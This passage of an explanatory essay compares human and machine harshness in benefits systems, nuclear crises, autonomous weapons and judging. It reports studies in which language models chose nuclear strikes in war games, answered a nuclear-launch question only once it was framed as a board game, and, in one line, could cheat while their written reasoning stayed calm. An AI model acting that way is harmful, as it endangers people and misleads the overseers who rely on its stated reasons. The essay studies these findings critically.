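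That figure concerns cases in which the computer made the determination, the Associated Press (2017) reported. About 93 of every 100 such fraud findings that the state reviewed were wrong. This is not MiDAS's error rate for all benefit claims, because most claims never led to an accusation of fraud. By early 2017 the state had confirmed more than 20,000 false findings, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Some involved claims dating back to 2007, because the agency had also run the system on old records.

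False accusations of fraud were hard to fight. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that Michigan's unemployment agency had not properly notified people, so they could not appeal in time. The agency then took money from their wages and tax refunds. Bridge Michigan, a news site, reported on a Ford worker who lost a quarter of each pay cheque, more than $14,000 in all. The deductions continued after a federal judge ordered the agency to suspend collection.

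The agency had designed MiDAS to operate without human oversight. In 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan (2024). Saving money is therefore a plausible motive, though the debt is weaker evidence of it than the savings target in Australia's budget.

The state settled a federal lawsuit in 2017 by agreeing to reform its fraud procedures. In a second case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the plaintiffs were entitled to compensation, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. Michigan Public (2022) reported that some people the agency had falsely accused could not claim a share.

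During the pandemic, the same agency made the opposite mistake and paid out at least $3.9 billion improperly, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion improper unemployment payments, audit says*. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023) that lawmakers from both parties had urged it to get money out quickly. The agency had not yet replaced MiDAS, so it was far too severe in one period and far too lax in another with the same core computer system.

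### Would human officials have been kinder?

The harsh decisions in Australia and Michigan often came from a failure to check the facts, a more basic problem than a lack of sympathy. An Australian compliance officer who phoned an employer and learned that the recipient's job had ended in December would have dropped the case, even without feeling sorry for the recipient. Sympathetic staff with the power to stop a case would surely have spared some people too. In the Netherlands, though, staff did notice the hardship, and the policy still took years to change.

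The burden of proof caused much of the harm in all three countries. When evidence is missing, the designers decide whether the person or the state loses, and neither choice is more logical than the other. Suppose a department writes to 100 people about a discrepancy and 60 don't answer. If silence counts as proof of a debt, a program will raise 60 debts. If the department must prove the debt, the same program will raise none of them until an official finds more evidence, and the state will lose some money it was owed.

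Automation made these choices more dangerous. It made weak accusations easier to make, so agencies could make far more of them, and it repeated the same error in every similar case. In a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission described Robodebt as "extremely rigid" because the coded rules stayed in force until people changed them. People who had heard about the harm took almost three years to change the rules.

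### The systems nobody investigates

Scandals are a biased sample. A program that pays the right benefit on time attracts no inquiry, and neither does an official who wrongly refuses 30 claims a year. In an invented example, 6 of 200 automated systems and 20 of 200 offices run by hand are unduly harsh. If all 6 harsh systems cause scandals because each affects thousands of people, but only one of the harsh offices does, automation will look six times as bad in the newspapers, even though the offices are more than three times as likely to be harsh.

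Some automated systems are designed to grant benefits. The SVB, which pays Dutch child benefit, has turned the legal rules into a series of questions that a program works through to reach a decision. The agency says in *Algorithms and child benefit* that this prevents errors that can lead to debt and gives staff more time for individual cases. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register also lists a program that identifies which children of the scandal's victims are owed an allowance, and staff check unusual cases by hand.

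These accounts come from the agencies themselves and don't compare the programs with human officials deciding the same claims. Official success rates can also measure the wrong thing. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025) states that for many years more than 99.9% of monthly benefit payments have gone out on time. But these payments are advances, so a family could receive every one on time and still be told to pay it all back.

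Independent audits would give a fairer picture of automated decisions because they could include systems that caused no scandal, such as those that pay people faster than officials did. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia publish the rules its automated systems use and consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

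## Would machines be more ruthless than people in war?

A nuclear missile can't be called back after launch, whereas Australia could refund the money its government had wrongly claimed. In a military crisis, the decision is usually whether to escalate. A machine without fear or pity might escalate sooner than a person would, but it would also lack the anger and panic that make people shoot too soon.

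### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the bunker near Moscow that received the warning. Relations between the two countries were tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov's job was to pass warnings to his superiors, who would advise the country's leaders about retaliation. He reported a malfunction instead, and he was right. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the false alarm.

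Petrov gave reasons as well as a feeling, though people often tell this story as one of human feeling correcting a machine. He told *The Washington Post* in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". He had also learned in training that an American first strike would be massive, so five missiles made little sense. The satellite system was new and he didn't trust it, and ground radar showed nothing.

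A program could have reasoned the same way. Suppose a real attack is a tenth as likely as a malfunction. Suppose also that a real attack would begin with only five missiles 1 time in 100, while a malfunction would look like a handful of missiles half the time. The odds that the warning is real are then 1/10 × 0.01/0.5, or 1 to 500. A cruder program that relayed every warning the satellites rated as reliable would have reported an attack. Neither program has emotions, but only the first accounts for the chance that its sensors are wrong.

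Emotion may still have contributed to Petrov's decision, which he later called a 50–50 guess at best. An officer that unsure who dreaded starting a nuclear war would lean towards calling the warning false. An officer who feared dying in a surprise attack, or being punished for missing one, might lean the other way. Petrov thought his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported an attack. A machine in that bunker would have replaced whichever officer was on duty, who was only sometimes Petrov.

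### Playing a nuclear crisis to win

The most alarming evidence about machines and nuclear war comes from a tournament between three LLMs: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had them play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

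Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of choices. Most people would call that a withdrawal, so the models were a little less uncompromising than Payne suggests when he concludes that none chose accommodation or withdrawal.

The table shows how often each model reached three levels of the scale, as a share of its games.

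| Model | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the first of these levels in 95% of games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the figure appears to include threats to destroy cities, which rank higher on the scale than a limited strike. The share of games in which a side fired a nuclear weapon may therefore be lower. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war either. Both of its all-out wars began when random accidents built into the game pushed its choices up the scale. Gemini chose all-out war once.

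The rules rewarded force. Whichever side chose the more forceful option generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a big enough lead won the game. A player who conceded would lose ground unless the opponent conceded more. The victory conditions did not count civilian deaths. The scenarios added to the pressure with warnings, for example that players would lose their allies if they backed down. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the instructions included a warning that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

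Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether the models were harsher than people. People destroy each other's armies in board games without being ruthless, and they might have behaved much like the models under the tournament's rules. The tournament does show that the models will threaten mass killing, and sometimes carry it out, when the game rewards it.

The models often justified this with arguments about reputation that resemble Schelling's reasoning about commitment. During one escalation, Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve", and then chose several nuclear strikes.

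GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when the game had a deadline. In open-ended games it mostly held back, and it lost all four against other models. When it played against itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. In games with a deadline, where a losing side would run out of time, it reached the level of limited nuclear use or higher every time and won six of eight against other models, though it still tried to restrict its strikes to military targets. Payne suspects that it learned restraint in training, and that the prospect of certain defeat could override that restraint.

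Payne also suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. That is possible, though LLMs can have emotion-like states that change their choices, and Payne acknowledges that they may pick up emotional biases from language. Payne's other explanation is that no great-power crisis has yet ended in nuclear war, and if one had, there might be nobody left to discuss human restraint. People's aversion to nuclear weapons may therefore be weaker than it looks from the record since 1945.

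### Asking a model for advice

Models are much less aggressive when nobody tells them to win. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had experts in international relations write 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Varying the country that needed advice and adding sentences to some scenarios produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 responses.

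In about half of the scenarios, the model had to recommend one of five levels of escalation: none, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Each model recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 8% to 23% of its answers. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The eight models included GPT-5.2, which reached the level of nuclear use in all of Payne's deadline games.

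The answers also varied between runs, so whatever is wrong with these models as military advisers, it isn't that they apply a rule too rigidly. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, that figure was 42%.

Consistency wouldn't make a model safe either. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and recommended "no escalation" most often, in 58% of responses. But it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

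On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be strategically sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. When they asked the models to explain their answers, a quarter of the responses about China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

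Jensen and colleagues did not ask people the questions, partly because even experts disagree so much that a fair baseline would need a wide range of experts. Nobody knows whether human advisers would recommend nuclear threats in 8% of these cases, 23%, or more.

### Holding back in Japanese

An experiment in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gives a clue about where a model's restraint comes from. Nine models advised a country in the last round of a strategy game. The country had nuclear weapons and its opponent did not, so launching guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. The instructions told each model that its leaders expected it to win, and deliberately did not mention civilians, suffering or ethics.

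In one version, the country was already certain to win, so the strike would achieve nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of trials when the instructions were in English, but never when they were in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of trials in English and 17% in Japanese. When the country would lose without a strike, it launched at least 90% of the time in both languages.

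The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the pointless-strike version in English and told it to write its analysis in English, the model launched in 93% of trials. Telling it to write the analysis in Japanese reduced this to 37%, although the question was still in English.

The model often brought up morality without being prompted. In one Japanese trial, it wrote that it had no reason to accept the "moral cost" of a strike. In the 30 English trials without instructions about reasoning, it used moral words in 13. It launched in one of those 13 and in 11 of the other 17. Touchent can't say whether the moral words caused the restraint, because the model produced its reasoning and its decision together.

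One possible explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a model reasoning in Japanese draws on it. But no model mentioned either city, and Claude Sonnet also never launched the pointless strike in French. If the explanation is right, the restraint came from the feelings of people who wrote about the bomb, whether or not the model has anything like those feelings. Five of the nine models, however, launched in most trials whatever the language, even when the strike was pointless.

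### Language models and human experts

Two earlier studies used models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of the same model run eight countries for 14 simulated days, again with no human players. All five models they tested escalated, often suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reported that simple changes to how people used the models substantially reduced escalation in a similar game.

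*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a war game. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played advisers to the US president during a crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon against a swarm of Chinese vessels. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game.

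The results of this study are more mixed than Payne's summary, which says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the new weapon select targets automatically. Differences in the second move followed no clear pattern.

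The president's instructions put protecting American service members first and avoiding escalation last. Adding these instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels and the other two models less likely to hold fire. Concern for one's own side can be a reason to escalate, for people as well as machines.

The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. When Lamparth and colleagues told them that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, the models' decisions did not change significantly. The simulated team members also agreed with one another far too readily, whereas real advisers argue, and a reluctant one can make the others reconsider.

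An older comparison seems to support the popular claim more directly. Both studies cite Emery's research on war games in which the US military replaced human players with computer models. The models played more "rationally" but used nuclear weapons more. Emery thought they lacked the empathy that human players develop when a realistic game makes them feel the weight of a decision. Rivera and colleagues report another hypothesis, that the models left out the non-material harms of war. That would be the same fault as leaving the harm of jail out of a detention rule, and a designer could correct it by including those harms.

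### Would the public use nuclear weapons?

Surveys give another human baseline, and they suggest that many people would support a nuclear strike if it were more likely to work than a conventional one. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans an invented news story in which al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons, and the expected number of civilian deaths was the same. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work.

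*Atomic Aversion* concludes that the American public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and mainly considers whether they would be useful. In a later survey by Sagan and Valentino, 60% of Americans approved of killing two million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. A researcher writing in Lawfare found similar attitudes in experiments in the United States and India. Between 37% and 54% of respondents supported a nuclear strike on a target without nuclear weapons, even when a foreign country carried it out.

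People answer other questions differently. In a survey described by UMass Amherst, 83% of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a civilian area. Many people may hold this view in general but abandon it when a scenario offers a military advantage, much as Claude Sonnet mostly showed restraint when working in Japanese until its side was about to lose.

We can't conclude from these percentages whether people or models are more ruthless, because the scenarios were so different. The leaders who decide whether to launch nuclear weapons may also be more cautious than the public. But the respondents presumably had ordinary emotions, and for many of them pity for foreign civilians did not outweigh concern for their own soldiers.

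### Robots without anger

In war, the equivalent worry is about autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that a person activates such a weapon, which then selects and attacks targets without further approval. The person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Some armed drones are not autonomous because a human operator decides when to fire, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

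The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case that machines without emotion could be more humane than soldiers in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Arkin argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is clear that a person is hostile. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot the driver of a car that fails to stop, whereas a robot can let the car come closer. A robot would also feel no anger about dead comrades or wish for revenge, and it need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as people under stress often do.

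Arkin drew on a survey by the US Army's medical service of about 1,300 soldiers and 450 marines in Iraq in 2006. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. More than a third of each group said they would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Nearly 10% admitted mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property when they didn't need to. Those who reported a lot of anger were almost twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as those who reported little.

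This is fairly good evidence that anger makes soldiers crueller, although angry soldiers had often seen more fighting, which could affect their behaviour in other ways. It doesn't show that robots would do better. They would first have to tell a fighter from a farmer carrying a spade. The laws of war also forbid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military advantage. Somebody has to decide what "excessive" means, just as somebody has to decide what "good cause" means in the benefits rule.

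Arkin did not claim that existing robots could do this. Arkin proposed a software "governor" that would check every planned attack against the laws of war and the mission's rules, and block it unless it passed. The design left out other human emotions but included a substitute for guilt, a number that would rise if an attack did more harm to civilians than the robot had predicted. Once the number rose far enough, the robot would lose the use of its weapons.

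### The soldiers who hold their fire

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, replies to arguments like Arkin's. It accepts that fear and anger can lead soldiers to kill civilians, but argues that compassion is one of civilians' best protections. A soldier who can imagine the victim as a member of his own family may be unable to shoot. Removing emotion would remove this restraint along with the fear and anger.

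The massacre at My Lai in Vietnam supports both sides. In March 1968, American soldiers whose company had recently lost men to mines and booby traps killed hundreds of unarmed villagers. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between some of the soldiers and a group of villagers hiding from them. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown to safety. A robot with Arkin's governor would have had no desire for revenge and should have refused to fire on the villagers. But if the robot's operators had marked everyone in the village as an enemy, no robot would have protected the villagers as Thompson did.

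Soldiers sometimes spare people they could legally kill. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell didn't shoot at a half-dressed enemy soldier running along a trench, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell wrote that such a man is visibly a fellow creature. The soldier was a lawful target, so a robot that only checked the law could have shot him.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a girl of about five or six who walked around his sniper team's position in Afghanistan with some goats. The team realised she was reporting their location to Taliban fighters by radio. Scharre believes the laws of war would have allowed them to kill her, but nobody suggested it.

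A designer who had heard this story could add a rule against shooting children, and a machine that recognised children reliably would follow it without feeling anything. The machine might also have had less reason to shoot the girl, since it wouldn't have feared for its life. But rules cover only the cases their writers imagined or had heard about, and nobody would have written one about trousers. The soldiers could respond to the person in front of them without a rule. LLMs can generalise better than a list of rules, but their answers about nuclear crises are unstable, which is a reason not to rely on them to judge unforeseen cases.

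No one knows how often soldiers hold back out of compassion. Armies investigate at least some of the killings of civilians by their soldiers, but they keep no record of the civilians their soldiers spare. This makes compassion much harder to count than the anger reported in Arkin's survey.

### Orders that a machine would carry out

*Losing Humanity* also argues that a dictator could use robots against protesters without worrying that the robots would change sides. This objection would apply even to robots that never made a mistake, because it concerns their obedience.

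One person's refusal may achieve little. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced and later imprisoned him, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more in the crackdown. Mass refusal is more powerful, and the fear of it restrains governments. A ruler who needs 10,000 soldiers to clear a square can't be sure how many will fire, whereas a ruler with 10,000 armed drones has to worry only about refusal by the people who program and operate them.

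Arkin argues that a robot could be designed to refuse unlawful orders, and would do so more dependably than a frightened conscript. But it would refuse only as long as the people in charge of its software wanted it to, since an engineer can delete a rule much faster than a general can rid a soldier of his conscience.

Touchent found that several of today's LLMs, particularly Claude Sonnet, would not answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the same decision was presented as a move in a board game, all nine models answered. Soldiers can be deceived too, but once the shooting starts they can usually tell that the fighting is real.

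The machine in these cases has no desire to hurt anyone. It would carry out a merciful commander's orders just as reliably, including an order to spare prisoners whom angry soldiers might have killed. A machine army would make the outcome depend more on a few people at the top, which is good for civilians only if those people are kinder than their troops.

### The talks in Geneva

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report set out elements that a new agreement could contain.

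In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups urged governments to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, using that report as the basis. The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November without agreeing to this. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that they decided to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028. Any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision because it works by consensus. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker wording to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

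News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross as saying that 163 states, most of the world's governments, backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly in October. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to limit the rest. This would outlaw a system that hunts soldiers but could still allow one that shoots down incoming missiles.

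Under a ban of this kind, a person would still decide whether to kill another person, and could act out of mercy or revenge. But someone with only seconds to approve each target a computer suggested would have little chance to do either. According to Mint, activists say armed drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. The expert group has two years to draft an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding.

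## Does a just decision need mercy, and could a machine show it?

The laws of war allowed Orwell to shoot the soldier who was holding up his trousers, but he chose not to. Rules also allow courts and benefits offices to treat some people severely, and many people think a good official will sometimes show mercy instead. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether mercy is part of justice or a departure from it, and the answer affects whether a machine could show it.

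### Aristotle's flexible ruler

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle (384–322 BC) explains how a good law can lead to a bad decision. Laws have to be general, but human affairs vary too much for one rule to fit every case. Legislators therefore write a rule that suits most cases, knowing that it will sometimes give the wrong result. When a case comes up that the legislators did not foresee, Aristotle says, the judge should decide as they would have if they had known about it. He calls this equity, and compares it to the ruler made of lead that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

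Equity would probably help the benefit claimant who filed on day 32 after a week in hospital. If the legislators set the 30-day limit to stop people putting off their claims, they had no reason to penalise a patient. But equity can also make a decision harsher. If the café banned dogs to keep the place clean, equity would extend the ban to the muddy goat. Aristotle's equitable person is gentler than this suggests, because he tends to take less than his share even when the law is on his side.

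None of this obviously requires emotion. The judge has to work out what the legislators were trying to achieve, and some LLMs already take a rule's purpose into account. But a judge can't use equity to avoid a severe result that the legislators foresaw and wanted. If they had debated hospital stays and voted against any exception, a judge who excused the claimant would be overruling them.

### Seneca's case against pity

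The Roman philosopher Seneca addressed *On Clemency* (English edition by Standard Ebooks) to the young emperor Nero. One of his definitions of mercy is a tendency towards mildness in inflicting punishment. He considers cruelty the opposite of mercy, but thinks a strict person can still be merciful. He also distinguishes mercy, which "is combined with reason", from pity, which he calls a disease of the mind. Pity, in his account, is distress at the sight of suffering, regardless of its cause. He complains of people who would let the worst criminals out of prison because the criminals wept.

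Seneca, a Stoic, knew that his school had a reputation for severity. He replies that a wise man does everything that people who feel pity do, such as rescuing a shipwrecked sailor or freeing a captive, but does it with a calm mind. The wise man also helps more effectively, because sorrow makes people bad at planning. Seneca therefore expects a decision-maker undisturbed by emotion to be kind, but his wise man already has the goal of being useful to everyone. Hume would say that the kindness comes from that goal, and that a calm man with a different goal could be cruel.

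Seneca also distinguishes mercy from pardon. Pardon spares people a punishment they ought to receive, so a wise man, who never neglects what he ought to do, does not grant it. But he can show mercy by concluding that a lighter penalty, or none, is just. He will reprimand rather than punish an offender young enough to reform, and he may acquit someone whom others tricked into a crime. Seneca admits that the distinction is largely about words.

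The definition of mercy matters more when the judge is a machine. If mercy means finding the penalty that really fits, a program could apply some of Seneca's reasons for leniency by checking a defendant's age or looking for evidence that the defendant was deceived. Virginia's risk score counted youth against defendants, but a sentencing program could count it in their favour.

Other writers define mercy as going below the just penalty. The philosopher William Ransome describes retributive justice as a balance between the severity of the wrong and that of the punishment, and suggests that mercy may be incompatible with it in criminal law. If three years is the balanced sentence, two years is too little. According to UConn School of Law's lecture summary *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez holds that justice concerns what people deserve and that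 mercy is by definition undeserved. A just decision would then never need mercy, although a humane legal system might. Under Seneca's definition, however, a judge who ignores the reasons for leniency has not reached a just decision.

### The case that mercy needs feeling

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1993), in *Equity and Mercy*, connects Aristotle's idea of equity with Seneca's idea of mercy. The Greek word *epieikeia* can mean either, and she thinks the two belong together. A judge who looks closely at how someone came to do wrong will often find obstacles that the general rule leaves out, such as poverty or a violent home, so attention to detail tends to lead to leniency. Nussbaum compares the merciful judge to the reader of a novel, who can follow a character's whole life, see the wrong they have done, and still not want the harshest punishment.

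This comparison suggests one way mercy might depend on emotion. *Narrative Intelligence*, a chapter on judging, quotes Nussbaum's view that readers learn what life can do to people "by seeing and feeling". A judge who felt nothing might read the whole file and miss the important details. Patients with vmPFC damage seemed to overlook harmful intentions, but this made their judgements more lenient. A machine might also learn to notice those details from millions of stories, without feeling anything.

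A second argument is that mercy depends on motive. Seneca also defines mercy as restraining the mind from vengeance when one has the power to take it, and a machine with no desire for vengeance has nothing to restrain. Or suppose that a program cancelled one prison sentence in every hundred at random. The lucky prisoners would receive leniency they didn't deserve, but few people would call it mercy, because nobody chose it for the prisoners' sake. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine without emotion can be merciful in the full sense, but it doesn't imply longer sentences, because a program can shorten a sentence without any motive.

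### Could the judge have been the defendant?

Some legal scholars would keep human judges even if machines made better decisions. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect people to eventually lose their advantage over machines in spotting disastrous errors, so they defend human judgement on grounds that don't depend on results. They argue that in a democracy, those who make decisions should themselves be exposed to decisions of the same kind, a condition they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts someone of theft this year could be on trial next year, which gives the juror's task a "there but for the grace of god" quality. By this standard, the legal system should not use robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

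In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that mercy is impossible to automate, even in principle. The summary of Brennan-Marquez's lecture makes the weaker claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate".

Role-reversibility, the possibility that a judge could end up in the position of the person being judged, is a weak guide to how lenient judges will be. A judge with a secure salary is unlikely ever to claim unemployment benefit, and a 60-year-old judge will never again be a teenager facing a juvenile court. Judges can also imagine being the victim, and the mock jurors mostly sympathised with the victim until they heard from the defendant.

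The argument is stronger as a claim about equality, that nobody should hold power over others while being exempt from it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. If one of those ends is to stop a privileged group from judging everyone else, a program that applied the same deadline to legislators, judges and its own programmers might achieve it. But a rule can apply to everyone and still affect only some people. The ministers who defended Robodebt were unlikely to receive one of its letters. The principle may be more useful when applied to the people who design and approve an automated system than to the system itself.

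### Is predicting a good judge the same as judging?

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, takes the opposite view, that only results should count. He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average human judges decide the same cases, and a panel of experts assesses their written opinions without knowing who wrote which. Volokh would consider the program good enough to be a judge if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as well as the average judge's did. He doesn't claim that such a program exists.

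The panel can look for compassion as well as legal skill. Volokh answers the objection that a machine can't be compassionate by saying that people should want "wise or compassionate judgments rather than wise or compassionate judges". The claimant who filed on day 32 would probably agree, since a compassionate judgment would help them pay the rent whether or not the judge felt compassion.

However, the panel could share the judges' weaknesses. If it assessed one opinion at a time, it might praise a program's compassion towards the father of a sick child and never notice that the program ruled against the cartel's man on the same legal question. A further test suggested by Volokh would help. Researchers could give the program the same case twice, changing only a witness's race or sex, and clear the first version from its memory before showing it the second. They can't do this reliably with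 a human judge, who would remember the case.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even a perfect prediction of a good judge's ruling isn't a judgement. The article's example is an imaginary "syntax monster" that studies patterns in existing texts and can predict every court opinion word for word. Suppose the monster becomes a judge and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. Its opinion contains excellent legal reasons, because a human judge's would have. But if Tom asks why he really has to pay, the only true answer is that certain words tend to follow certain others, which explains the ruling but doesn't justify it. An economist could publish the monster's market forecasts without this problem, because a forecast doesn't need a moral or legal justification.

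Volokh accepts that a program's stated reasons may differ from the process that produced its decision, but says that human judges often don't know their real reasons either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that a justification given after the decision is not enough, because in many cases the law allows several outcomes, and whether one of them is right depends partly on whether it was chosen for reasons through a fair process.

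This objection is strong against a program that only imitates officials. Suppose a benefits agency trains a program to predict what its caseworkers would do with each late claim. If the caseworkers are irritable on Mondays, the program will learn to refuse more claims on Mondays. If it also learns to write their letters, it will include the respectable reasons they usually give. The objection is weaker against the program with the 30-day rule, which refuses the claim because it is late, a legal reason though a crude one.

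LLMs are harder to classify. Ebrahimi Afrouzi assumes that AI will always decide by correlation, however advanced it becomes. Human brains also run on processes that have nothing to do with right and wrong, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that conscious reasoning can't be reduced to the activity of neurons, while an algorithm can be reduced to the activity of its circuits. A defender of LLMs would reply that a network built from correlations might still reason at a higher level.

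Experiments haven't settled whether a model's written reasoning drives its decisions. The language in which Claude Sonnet wrote its reasoning affected how often it launched simulated nuclear strikes, but a version steered towards desperation could cheat while its written reasoning stayed calm.

### A judge that never makes exceptions

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2025) imagines a new country in 2030 whose only judge is an LLM called Judge.AI. Citizens can ask it in advance whether an action is legal, and it will give the same answer if the case comes to court. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, have to welcome this machine because they value predictability most. The article explicitly doesn't argue that the machine would be good. The formalism that Posner and Saran found in GPT-4o and GPT-5 makes the idea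 more plausible.

Kieffaber considers how Judge.AI would sentence Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, who gets five years for stealing bread to feed his family. Judge.AI would impose the five years if the statute required them. Kieffaber defends this by arguing that hope of mercy may have encouraged Valjean to steal, and that the certainty of a sentence would probably have deterred him. But Kieffaber also accepts that the family would almost certainly have starved without food. If the threat of prison had stopped Valjean, his family would have suffered, and sentencing records would not include that harm.

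Kieffaber also answers that applying a bad law exactly as written exposes its faults, so people demand a better one. This would help the next hospital patient but not the one whose claim the agency has already refused. Kieffaber concedes that people would suffer while they waited for the law to change, and in Australia and the Netherlands the wait lasted years. The machine would also obey without limit. Kieffaber writes that "when the Holocaust is duly enacted, it doesn't even resign its post".

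Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that an LLM could not apply the law neutrally, because deciding what a legal term means and whether it applies always involves value judgements. Kieffaber accepts that some legal terms have no definite meaning, but says Judge.AI could settle their meaning by flipping a coin, as long as it announced the result beforehand. The coin might determine, for example, that a hospital stay is not "good cause" for a late claim. Everyone would then know the rule, but some patients would still be unable to file on time.

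### Mercy for whom?

Mercy can also be unfair. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that taking discretion away from officials promotes freedom and equality, because it reduces some people's power over others. Virginia's judges, for instance, used their discretion in favour of young defendants but also against Black ones.

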